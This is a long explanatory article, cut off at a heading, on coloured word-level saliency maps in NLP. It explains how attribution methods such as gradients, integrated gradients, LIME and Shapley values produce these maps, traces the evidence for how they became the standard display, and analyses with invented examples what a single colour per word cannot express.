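# Coloured saliency maps over words: how they became the standard display of explanations in language processing, and what limits them

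## What a saliency map over text shows and how it is made

A saliency map over text colours each word, or piece of a word, in a passage according to its influence on a computer model's output. The model may be a classifier, which sorts texts into classes such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, or a generator, which writes a continuation. People who build or audit such models use the maps to see which parts of the input an output depended on. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) describe the "colorized saliency map over word tokens" as the most common form for explanations of this kind in language processing.

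Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into units called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "overlong" may be split into two, "over" and "long". A token that is only part of a word is called a subword. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred), and everything it does after that is arithmetic on those lists.

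An attribution score is a number for how much one part of the input contributed to one output of the model, under a stated method. For a text of *n* units, an attribution method returns *n* scores, all for the same chosen output. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) state in their survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that this output must be a single number, which means one class or, for generated text, one class at one step of generation. A ten-token answer therefore has ten sets of scores, and a review has one map for the class "positive" and may have quite a different one for "negative".

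### An invented example

Suppose a sentiment model reads the review "Not bad, but overlong." Its output is one number, above zero for a favourable review and below zero for an unfavourable one, and it gives 0 for an empty text. That value for an input without information is the baseline. For this review the output is −0.20. The model and all its numbers are invented. An attribution method splits the −0.20 among the words (the comma and the full stop get nothing):

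| Word | Attribution score | Score divided by 0.60, the largest magnitude | Colour, with blue for positive and red for negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not | +0.50 | +0.83 | strong blue |
| bad | −0.10 | −0.17 | faint red |
| but | 0 | 0 | none |
| overlong | −0.60 | −1.00 | full red |

A reader who sees a blue word at the start, a red one at the end and hardly any colour in between will probably conclude that the model counted "Not" in the film's favour and the film's length against it. The colours don't show the total, so the reader would have to weigh one patch of blue against two patches of red by eye to learn that the verdict was mildly negative.

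### Where the scores come from

In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the chosen output for the text $x$, and $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$.

The gradient gives the cheapest scores. It lists, for every number in a token's embedding, how fast the output would change if that number changed slightly, and the length of this list, taken as an arrow in space, serves as the score:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert_2$$

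One forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores of all tokens. Gradient norms are never negative, so a map of them uses only one colour, and "Not" and "overlong" could both come out dark even though they affect the output in opposite directions. The gradient also describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though it raised the output from 0 to 1.

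Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

The result can be negative. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, contrast it with the plain gradient to distinguish sensitivity, how much the output would change if the input changed, from saliency, the effect the actual word had on the output. They credit the method to *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014), which differentiates with respect to the words themselves and then keeps only the magnitude. A review, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), likewise takes the absolute value of the sum. Readers therefore can't tell from the method's name in a caption whether the scores behind the map were signed.

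Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, repairs the flat spot by looking at the whole way from a neutral input to the real one. The method takes a baseline $b$, for instance embeddings of all zeros, moves from it to the real text in $m$ small steps, averages the gradients met on the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)$$

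For the function that goes flat, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the input's score is 1, the full change in the function's output. With enough steps, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. The four scores in the invented example also have this property. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps sufficient in most cases and used 100 to 1000 for a translation model. They also argued that their method is the only one of its family to satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since produced counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. They then offer four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class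 of methods.

Other methods need no gradients and treat the model as a closed box. The plainest deletes one word and records how far the output drops, which takes $n+1$ runs of the model. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes words in random combinations. From the invented review it would make mangled copies such as "Not overlong" and "bad but", run the model on each, and fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the words left in. The fitted weights $w_i$ are the scores:

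$$\min_w \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\Big(f(z) - \sum_i w_i z'_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z'_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is kept in the copy $z$ and 0 otherwise. The function $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies at a smaller distance $D$ from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly that weight falls off with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words that can have a nonzero weight, so most of a long text stays uncoloured by design.

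Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all orders in which one could add the words. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ words and $f(S)$ for the output when only the words in $S$ are present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

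Suppose the invented model outputs 0 for "Not" alone, −0.60 for "bad" alone and +0.40 for "Not bad". "Not" contributes 0 when it is added first and +1.00 when it is added after "bad", because it raises the output from −0.60 to +0.40. Its average contribution is +0.50. The word "bad" contributes −0.60 when it is added first and +0.40 when it is added after "Not", an average of −0.10. If "overlong" always lowers the output by 0.60 and "but" never changes it, the words' scores are exactly those in the table.

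Four words have 16 subsets and twenty have over a million, so in practice software estimates the Shapley values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper behind the program SHAP, showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if one weights the copies by a particular formula. The scores plus a base value (the output expected when no word is known) then equal the model's output, which LIME's own weights do not guarantee.

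Two methods whose scores sum correctly can still split the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the input of 1, which sets the minimum, while Shapley values assign half to each input. The researchers call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what fact about the function would settle the choice.

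Attention weights come from inside the model. Many language models contain attention mechanisms, components that blend information from all positions in the text and give each position a weight:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp e_i}{\sum_k \exp e_k}$$

where $e_i$ is a relevance value that the network computes for position $i$. The weights are positive, sum to one, and cost nothing extra, which makes them tempting as a map. But they belong to one point in the computation, and by then, as Bastings and Filippova object, the representation at each position may already contain information from other words. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found learned attention weights frequently uncorrelated with gradient-based scores, and could construct very different weights that left the prediction unchanged. Bastings and Filippova also record a reply, by Wiegreffe and Pinter, that such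 results do not rule attention out as an explanation in every case. As a stand-in for attribution scores, though, attention needs a defence that the other methods do not.

### From model to page

Making a coloured sentence from a trained model requires several decisions. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool, Sequence Salience, that makes all of them visible. It is for people who write prompts, the instructions given to a text generator.

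The user first chooses which output to explain by clicking one or more tokens of the model's answer. Clicking another word produces a new map over the same prompt. With a classifier, the user instead chooses a class, and then whether to explain the probability of that class or the raw value from which the model computes it.

The tool then runs the model and takes the gradient with respect to the embedding of every earlier token. This gives each token a list of numbers as long as its embedding, but a colour needs a single number. Sequence Salience offers two ways to get one: the norm of the list or its dot product with the embedding. Other researchers have summed the absolute values or taken the mean, in which positive and negative entries cancel.

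The next step, aggregation, combines the scores of small units into one score for a larger unit. Sequence Salience sums them, so "over" and "long" would become one word with one score, and it can do the same for sentences and paragraphs. Normalization then rescales the scores to fit the range of the colours. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) divides each gradient norm by the sum of the norms over all tokens, which turns the scores into shares between 0 and 1. The table above divides by the largest magnitude instead. With either method, a review whose scores were all ten times smaller would get the same picture.

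A colour scale then turns each score into a colour, and there is no settled convention for which scale to use. Red marks positive scores in Sundararajan and colleagues' figure of classified questions, but negative scores in a figure from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021). Finally, the program draws the text, usually with the colour behind the letters. Sequence Salience can draw it as running prose or with each token in its own box.

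### Two separate questions

A map can fail because its scores misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed. A faithful map may not look sensible, because a model may well rely on a stray punctuation mark, which the map would then colour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be impossible to meet.

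Saliency methods can disagree even when they score the same sentence for the same model. In a figure in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, the token "eastwood" scores highest under the gradient norm, lowest under both gradient times input and LIME, and in the middle under integrated gradients. Some disagreement is legitimate, since the methods define importance differently. To test which methods can be trusted for a specific purpose, Bastings and colleagues took existing sets of film reviews and online comments and added texts with inserted artificial tokens that alone determined the label. They then trained models on the mixture. These models labelled new texts containing the inserted tokens almost perfectly, while models trained on the original data did no better than chance, so the models trained on the mixture must have used the inserted tokens.

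A faithful method should then rank those tokens at the top. For BERT, a widely used language model of the time, between 87 and 100 per cent of the tokens ranked highest by gradient norm were the planted ones, across nine combinations of dataset and planted rule. Taking the mean of the same gradients instead of the norm lowered the figure to between 34 and 46 per cent. For an LSTM, an older kind of network, the norm reached only about 50 per cent in six of the nine cases. These results come from single training runs on two fairly small models and do not carry over to today's large generators. Still, a seemingly minor step in the pipeline can decide whether a map highlights the right words, and readers cannot tell from the finished colours which variant produced them.

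A map can also fail when its scores are perfectly faithful, if the reader misinterprets the colours. A reader might see the faint red on "bad" and suppose that the model overlooked the word, or give "overlong" extra weight because a long word makes a large red patch. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe this as a gap between the causes of a model's decision and the human-like behaviour that people read into highlighted text. Better attribution methods alone will not close it. Studying the gap also requires a different kind of experiment, in which the model hardly matters. For their main study of readers, Schuff and colleagues coloured the words with random scores because they only needed to know how people interpreted the colours.

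## The record of papers and software: how coloured words became the standard

The evidence that coloured words are the usual display comes mainly from one count of 50 papers. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, sorted the papers by the technique behind each explanation and by the way its authors displayed it. The rows of their table add up as follows:

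| Technique behind the explanation | Papers | Papers with a saliency display |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 29 | 29 |
| Surrogate model | 8 | 4 |
| Rules and programs, steps of a derivation, or similar examples | 13 | 0 |
| All | 50 | 33 |

Feature importance covers any technique that scores parts of the input, including attribution methods. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the one being explained, like the linear model that LIME fits. After saliency, the most common display was a printout of rules, trees or programs, which eight papers used.

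To find the papers, Danilevsky and colleagues searched the titles at four large conferences on language processing between 2013 and 2019 for terms such as "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparent". They got 107 hits and kept the 50 on explaining how a model arrives at its result. At least two people read each paper. Each paper received one main label for technique and one for display, even if it used several techniques or displays.

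Besides coloured sentences, their saliency category includes grids that match the words of a sentence to the words of its translation, and displays of relations that a model extracted, so the number of papers with coloured running text is probably below 33. The title search undercounts, because it misses papers that print one coloured sentence as an illustration but are otherwise about translation or sentiment, and there are probably many of those. At least three of the table's representative papers, including LIME, appeared at conferences outside the four, so the actual selection may have been looser than described.

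Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, worked with far more papers. They retrieved over 14,000 and used a large language model to discard the irrelevant ones, which left about 2,000. The model then labelled each paper by its type of method and several other properties, and its labels agreed with those of human experts more than 90 per cent of the time. The classes for presentation are broad (scores, visualizations, examples, text), so the count does not show how many papers used coloured words. It does suggest that coloured words now compete with natural-language explanations, in which the explanation is itself a piece of text. Nearly half of the papers outside language processing now use explanations of this kind, and Calderon and Reichart date the substantial increase to the arrival of large language models.

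The other evidence consists of passing remarks. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, write that "heat maps over words" are often used to communicate saliency scores. *What Did I Say Again?* (2024), a study of conversational shopping, describes colour highlighting as a common method for explaining classifiers. These remarks show that specialists take the display for granted, but they are not based on a count of how often it is used.

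The word "highlight" is also ambiguous in this literature. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of datasets of explanations, uses it for a yes-or-no selection of words or sentences, also called an extractive rationale. Readers therefore have to check whether the "highlights" in a paper are unshaded selections or shaded maps.

### Where the display came from

Highlighted text is older than neural language models. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a review of 263 papers on text visualization from 1992 to 2017, in which typographic displays (highlighted text and word clouds) were among the most common types. Search engines highlight query words in titles and snippets so that people can see where on a page their terms occur. Each highlight marks a match that anyone can check against the query.

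With text classifiers the marking could carry a score. The older, linear kind of classifier gives each word of its vocabulary a fixed weight and adds the weights up:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i c_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of word $i$, $c_i$ is the number of times it occurs, and $b$ is a constant. If "overlong" has the weight −0.60, every occurrence lowers the output by 0.60, regardless of the surrounding words. Colouring a text by these weights leaves out only the constant. Danilevsky and colleagues list logistic regression, a model of this type, among the techniques that are explainable by nature, and remark that researchers now seldom present such models as explainable. That would help explain why a search for "explainability" finds so few early examples.

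The term saliency map came from image recognition. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) traces gradient scores for text back to Simonyan and colleagues, who took the gradient of an image classifier's class score with respect to every pixel. One backward pass gave a value for each pixel, and those values formed a second image when arranged in the same layout as the pixels.

Words fit this scheme less neatly. When Li and colleagues applied the gradient to sentences in 2015, their heat maps gave each word a row of cells, one for each entry of its embedding. Even with one colour per word, a text looks different from a picture. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels with high scores merge into an ear or a wheel. Calderon and Reichart note that viewers grasp such regions immediately, and they contrast this with text, as does *Visual Knowledge Discovery with Artificial Intelligence*.

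Another precursor of the coloured sentence was the alignment grid from machine translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio built a translation model with an attention mechanism and displayed its weights as a grid, with the source words along one side and the translated words along the other. A source sentence of $S$ words and a translation of $T$ words give $S \times T$ weights. Each translated word has only $S$ weights, one for each source word, so one can show them by shading the source sentence instead of drawing a grid. A classifier has a single output, so its grid would have only one row, and one can shade its input text in the same way.

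Designers who needed to show the whole grid of attention weights used other displays. *SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) connects source and translated words with lines whose width shows the attention weight. In its main example, a model translates a German sentence about journeys that begin when it gets dark in the streets, but leaves out the darkness. The analyst sees a thick line from "dunkel" (dark) to the right place in the translation, concludes that attention worked correctly, and then traces the error to the search for the best complete sentence. Shading over the German words would have shown the attention weights for only one translated word at a time.

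By 2016 coloured running text was appearing beside other displays. LIME's paper shows a bar chart of the most important words next to the document, with the same words coloured by class. Arras and colleagues coloured whole newsgroup posts with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes the output backwards through the network layer by layer. Mullenbach and colleagues highlighted words in clinical notes to explain which medical codes a model assigned. Danilevsky and colleagues, in their survey, already call the heat map the "standard way" to visualize attention.

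### What the software draws

Attribution libraries usually include a function for drawing the scores. SHAP's text plot prints the passage with a coloured background behind each token. Captum, a library for the PyTorch framework, produces a small web table with the words shaded. AllenNLP Interpret, the Language Interpretability Tool and Ecco also colour tokens in place. Inseq, which is for text generators, prints a table of input tokens against output tokens, the same layout as the alignment grid. Calderon and Reichart regard computing SHAP values as a method of interpretation. For them, an explanation also requires drawing the values and telling the user how to read them, and the libraries' drawing functions do only the drawing.

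In the recent library *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), the form of the picture depends little on the method. The library offers ten attribution methods, four that perturb the input and six that use gradients. The user creates an explainer, runs it on a text and passes the result to the plotting function. In the classification example, a model that recognizes six emotions predicts joy for "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!", and the map shows "thrilled" as the main reason. The colours stand for classes, and their strength shows importance. Replacing LIME with integrated gradients would change one line of the program and produce the same kind of picture.

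Poché and colleagues note that attributions for generated text usually form a matrix of inputs and outputs. Their library avoids drawing this matrix by letting the user select one output token. In their example, the user selects "models" in a sentence about language models, and "language" in the input gets the strongest colour. Sequence Salience, the prompt-debugging tool, uses the same kind of selection.

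Libraries also determine which unit of text is coloured. Interpreto colours whole words by default, because word fragments and special tokens can be hard to interpret. Poché and colleagues, who developed it, compare it with SHAP, Captum, Inseq and Ferret. According to their table, none of the four lets the user choose between tokens, words and sentences. As developers of a new package, they have an interest in the comparison, but if the table is right, users of the other four get one fixed unit unless they write the aggregation themselves.

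*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts from industry and universities who used explanation methods for tasks such as spotting hate speech, detecting depression and matching résumés to jobs. SHAP and LIME were popular among them. Only four of the 15 said their methods met their goals. The interviews are indirect evidence about the display, because they concern methods, and someone can use SHAP without looking at its text plot.

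### Coloured prompts in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still publish token scores as shaded text, now mostly over prompts. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) want to audit models whose internals they cannot reach. They replace one token of the prompt with a close neighbour, collect many answers to both prompts, and measure how far the two sets of answers differ in meaning. They need many answers because these models vary their answers even when the prompt stays the same. Their paper opens with an example of two requests for legal advice, in which darker shades mark the words to which the model's answers are more sensitive. The shading emphasises the alleged crime in one request and the person's name in the other. The name ought to be irrelevant, so its emphasis would give an auditor a reason to look further.

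Rauba and colleagues' method also gives each token a p-value, which indicates how easily chance alone could produce such a difference. A single scale of shades cannot show both the size of an effect and its p-value, so two strong effects can look the same even when one is less certain. They also report the most influential tokens and their effect sizes in a table.

Liu and colleagues score tokens with gradients and provide an online demonstration where visitors can enter their own text. Their score for the token at position $t$ is

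$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2$$

where $J_t$ describes how the model's final internal state responds to small changes in the token's embedding, and $v$ picks out the aspect of that state which one wants to explain. One choice of $v$ targets a particular next word, another the whole set of probabilities for the next word, and a third the model's confidence. With the first choice, Liu and colleagues found that a small Llama model's prediction of "liberal" for a person depended most on "Columbia" earlier in the text, and its prediction of "conservative" on "the South". The same prompt can thus have three different maps for the same step of generation, and a caption has to state which one the reader is looking at.

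One can even draw such a map without running the language model. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company Infosys, presents highlighted prompts as a way to understand how generative systems weigh their input. Its scores come from GloVe, a fixed table that assigns each word 50 numbers. The method adds up the numbers of all words in the prompt, removes one word, and measures how much the sum changes in direction, length and individual entries. It never uses the model that will answer the prompt, so two quite different models would get identical maps. The method may well find the topic words of a prompt, but its finished maps would be hard to distinguish from those of Rauba or Liu, who do measure the model.

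Some of the latest work gives word highlighting a smaller role. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, describes highlighting as insufficient on its own but possibly useful alongside other forms of explanation.

### Colours that show activation

Some coloured text looks like a saliency map but contains no attribution scores. In 2015 Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei Li studied recurrent networks that read one character at a time. They coloured the characters of novels and program code by the activation of a single memory cell, which is the cell's numerical value at each position in the text. The colours made it obvious that one cell was active inside quotation marks and inactive outside them.

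Viewers such as Neuronpedia and SAE-Vis also use coloured text to display learned features. A learned feature is a recurring pattern across many units, which researchers extract from a large collection of activations, often with an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers read the texts on which it is most active, which the viewer displays with each token coloured by the feature's strength there.

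Unlike an attribution score, the activation $a_j(i)$ of feature $j$ at position $i$ doesn't depend on a choice of output. If a feature that responds to negation had activation 3 at "Not", 2 at "bad" and 0 elsewhere in the invented review "Not bad, but overlong.", a viewer would colour "bad" quite strongly. Although "bad" is not a negation, the model's internal state at that position already contains information from "Not". The attribution map of the same review gave "bad" a faint red for an unrelated reason.

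An active feature may also have no effect on the verdict. Poché and colleagues therefore treat finding out what a feature stands for and estimating its importance as separate steps. One of the estimates they offer multiplies the activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

$$a_j \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

This is gradient times input, applied to a feature instead of a word. If the gradient in the example is zero, both contributions (3 × 0 and 2 × 0) are zero, but the viewer's colours are as strong as before. A dark token in an attribution map means that the word affected the chosen output, while in an activation viewer it means that a feature was active when the model was at that token. Readers need a legend to tell which is meant.

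### Why it spread

None of these works measures why researchers chose to colour words. Some authors give reasons, but other reasons can only be inferred from the pattern of use.

The reason authors give most plainly for the display's popularity is that it is easy to understand. Danilevsky and colleagues write that saliency displays are popular because they are "visually perceptive" and different types of end users can easily understand them. They also find a heat map more user-friendly than a list of raw attention weights. *Explainable AI* (2021), a general review, repeats the explanation almost word for word, with a citation. The figures in Danilevsky and colleagues' survey offer little support for it. Of the 50 papers surveyed, 32 contain no standardized evaluation or only an informal one. In nine, people judged the explanations, and the number of judges ranged from 25 to one, in the study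 of clinical notes. Evidence about readers can therefore hardly explain why the display became popular before 2020.

Madsen and colleagues come close to contradicting the claim. They order ways of communicating explanations by abstraction, and scores for input tokens sit at the lowest level among explanations of single predictions because they must refer to specific tokens. They consider more abstract forms, such as an explanation in a sentence, typically easier to understand, though these may reflect the model less well. Coloured words may only look easy to understand. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), a study with medical documents, users rated coloured backgrounds as more helpful than bars for one type of article, contrary to the ranking expected from visualization research. Such a preference would help the display spread whether or not readers interpret it correctly.

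A second stated reason is that the software is easy to use. Calderon and Reichart found that people outside language processing favour SHAP and LIME, and think this is "likely" because the packages are easy to apply. This is a guess based on the pattern of use. It concerns the choice of method, and applies to the display only to the extent that users accept the picture the package draws.

*Summarizing text to embed qualitative data into visualizations* (2022) says marked-up text is useful to developers because it lets them see whether a model attends to the words they expect. In its example, a sentiment model attends mostly to "stiff" and "lifeless". The check is quick because developers read the words and scores together, but they can stop too soon. Poché and colleagues describe an imaginary user whose emotion classifier keeps making mistakes although the highlighted words look plausible.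 Only after switching to a different kind of explanation does the user discover the cause, which is that the data sources number the emotions inconsistently.

The first inferred reason is that coloured text suits the shape of the data. A text is a line of words, an attribution method returns one number per word, and colour can show that number without a second axis. If this explains the use of coloured text, people should choose other displays when the scores have two dimensions, and they mostly do. Bahdanau and colleagues drew a grid, Strobelt and colleagues drew lines, and Inseq prints a table. Interpreto and Sequence Salience can still use coloured text because the user first chooses an output, which removes a dimension. This reason fits the record better than the others proposed, although the evidence comes from only a handful of tools.

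Readability probably matters more in longer texts. The four words of the invented review would fit in a bar chart, but a 400-word prompt would need 400 labelled bars, and the reader would have to go back to the text to see what "not" negates. LIME's bar chart stayed manageable because the method keeps only a few words.

Convenience explains less about why coloured words became the standard. Shading a word takes a few lines of code, but so does drawing a bar chart, so ease of drawing can't explain why people prefer one to the other. Speed does help to explain why people compute scores for words in the first place. According to Poché and colleagues, a typical attribution takes a few seconds, while an analysis of learned features takes minutes for small runs and can take hours with large sparse autoencoders.

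Division of labour also helps explain why coloured words became the standard. Danilevsky and colleagues distinguish deriving an explanation, which scientists and engineers do, from presenting it, which they say should ideally be done by specialists in user experience. Calderon and Reichart observe that most researchers in language processing work on extracting insights from models, and few on communicating them. Researchers who propose a better way to compute scores still need a figure, and the kind used in an earlier paper or produced by software they already have is good enough for that purpose.

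## Formal analysis: what one colour per word cannot express

In the map of "Not bad, but overlong.", "Not" is strong blue and "bad" is faint red. The invented model behind that map returned 0 for "Not" alone, −0.60 for "bad" alone and +0.40 for "Not bad". A second invented model returns −0.20 for "Not" alone, −0.80 for "bad" alone and +0.40 for "Not bad". As in the first model, an empty text gives 0, "but" changes nothing and "overlong" always lowers the output by 0.60, so both models return −0.20 for the whole review.

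In the second model "Not" contributes −0.20 when it comes first and 0.40 − (−0.80) = +1.20 when it comes after "bad". Its Shapley value, the average of the two, is +0.50. The word "bad" contributes −0.80 when it comes first and 0.40 − (−0.20) = +0.60 when it comes after "Not", an average of −0.10. The first model had exactly these scores. A third model, which simply adds up fixed weights of +0.50, −0.10, 0 and −0.60, has them too. All three therefore produce the same map, but their outputs differ as soon as a word is missing:

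| Words present | Additive model | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not bad, but overlong | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Not, but overlong | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| bad, but overlong | −0.70 | −1.20 | −1.40 |

A reader who takes the faint red on "bad" as the amount the word contributes will expect the output to rise to −0.10 without it. This happens only in the additive model. In the second model, removing "bad" lowers the output from −0.20 to −0.80, so the reader is wrong about both the direction and the size of the change.

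### Interactions between words

The map leaves out the interaction between "Not" and "bad", which is the part of their joint effect that neither word has alone:

$$I_{ij} = f(\{i,j\}) - f(\{i\}) - f(\{j\}) + f(\varnothing)$$

The interaction is 0 in the additive model, 1.00 in the first and 1.40 in the second. Shapley values divide it equally between the two words, so in the second model each word gets 0.70 on top of its separate effect. This gives −0.20 + 0.70 = +0.50 for "Not" and −0.80 + 0.70 = −0.10 for "bad". Nobody can recover a word's separate effect and its share of the interaction from their sum alone.

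Interactions can also be negative. Suppose a model returns +0.60 for a review that contains "great", "superb" or both. In a review with both, each word has a Shapley value of +0.30, but deleting either one alone doesn't change the score. The map therefore overstates the effect of deleting one word, whereas it understated that effect for "bad".

A text of $n$ words has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of words, which is 6 for the invented review, 190 for a 20-word sentence and 79,800 for a 400-word prompt. Shapley values are weighted sums of the model's outputs, and $n$ such sums can't preserve both $n$ separate effects and all the pairwise interactions. Every map could therefore have come from many different models. Groups of three or more words can also have interactions of their own, and the map loses more information when they do.

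Some methods do score pairs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans (runs of neighbouring words) with human annotations. For BERT on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the best agreement between span pairs and the annotated pairs was 57.40 per cent. When only the individual tokens counted, the best agreement for span pairs was 78.26 per cent. The methods apparently find the right words more often than the right connections. Agreement with people doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, but the gap suggests that readers can't infer the connections from which words are dark.

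Pair scores are hard to draw on a line of text because each interaction involves two words, and colouring both doesn't show that they are linked. Colouring "Not" and "bad" green would work if they were the only pair, but with a second pair in the same sentence, the reader could not tell which green words belong together. Arcs above the text would show the pairs, but 190 arcs over one sentence are unreadable, and a square grid has the same number of cells to inspect. Strobelt and colleagues had this problem with their lines between source and translated words, and for each translated word they dropped the lines in the lowest quarter of the attention distribution. One can also give "Not bad" a single colour as a phrase, but this hides the interaction between the two words.

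Attention weights link pairs of words, but they don't measure how those words interact. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports weak and inconsistent correlations between raw attention weights and Shapley interaction values, although only from a preliminary look at selected sentences.

### Which output, and instead of what

To interpret any saliency map, a reader needs to know which output the scores explain and what alternative that output is compared with. Neither appears in the coloured text, though a caption can name the output. Jacovi and Goldberg, drawing on research into how people explain events, call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In their example, "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good explanation if the foil is drinking nothing, but not if the foil is drinking tea.

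A sentiment model with a single output has only one possible foil, since whatever counts for "favourable" counts against "unfavourable". With more classes, there are several foils to choose from. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) gives the example of a biography that a model labels "dentist". The words that explain why the model chose "dentist" rather than "accountant" differ from those that explain why it chose "dentist" rather than "surgeon".

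The choice is much wider for a language model, which picks each next token from tens of thousands. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That is reasonable, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the verb was "barking". Their contrastive version scores the difference between two outputs:

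$$s_i^{*} = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q_t(x) - q_f(x)\big) \cdot x_i$$

Here $q_t$ is the model's output for the target ("barking") and $q_f$ is its output for the foil. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the contrastive map is the ordinary map for "barking" minus the ordinary map for the foil. If "from" supports "crying" as much as it supports "barking", its contrastive score is zero and its colour disappears. The word that favours "barking" is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking". The model, the prompt and the prediction are the same in all three maps.

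Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one word and of which only one is grammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". They wrote rules to identify the evidence for the correct word, in this case "teenagers". Contrastive scores matched this evidence better overall than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. The advantage was mostly larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word.

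They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 per cent with ordinary gradient times input and 65.6 per cent with the contrastive version. When the scores came from deleting words, the contrastive version raised accuracy only from 63.1 to 64.6 per cent, but it raised the share of explanations that the students called useful from 46.5 to 64.9 per cent.

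The contrast may hardly matter for classifiers. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, computed contrastive and non-contrastive explanations for three types of model on four text-classification datasets and found high agreement between them. People who marked the relevant words in 100 biographies also chose mostly the same words in both settings.

Some of that agreement may come from the formula, though. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, who explain speech translation, show that subtracting probabilities fails when the target is far more likely than the foil. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.80 and the foil 0.01, and that hiding some part of the input halves both. That part has no bearing on the choice between them. Its ordinary score is 0.40, and its contrastive score is 0.40 − 0.005 = 0.395, almost the same.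 Conti and colleagues instead track the target's share of the two probabilities:

$$s = r_{\text{full}} - r_{\text{hidden}}, \qquad r = \frac{p_t}{p_t + p_f}$$

Here $p_t$ and $p_f$ are the probabilities of the target and the foil, and the score $s$ is the target's share with the full input minus its share with the part hidden. In the example the share stays at 0.988, so the score is zero. For English speech translated into French, maps made by subtracting probabilities correlated at 0.93 with the ordinary maps, while maps based on shares correlated at 0.33. These maps cover sound, not text, but the arithmetic is the same for words. Subtraction does work on the raw values $q$ from which a language model computes its probabilities, because $q_t - q_f$ is the logarithm of $p_t/p_f$, which doesn't change when both probabilities halve. So even a caption that names the foil may leave out how the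 target and foil were compared, which the reader needs to know.

### Generated text has a table of scores

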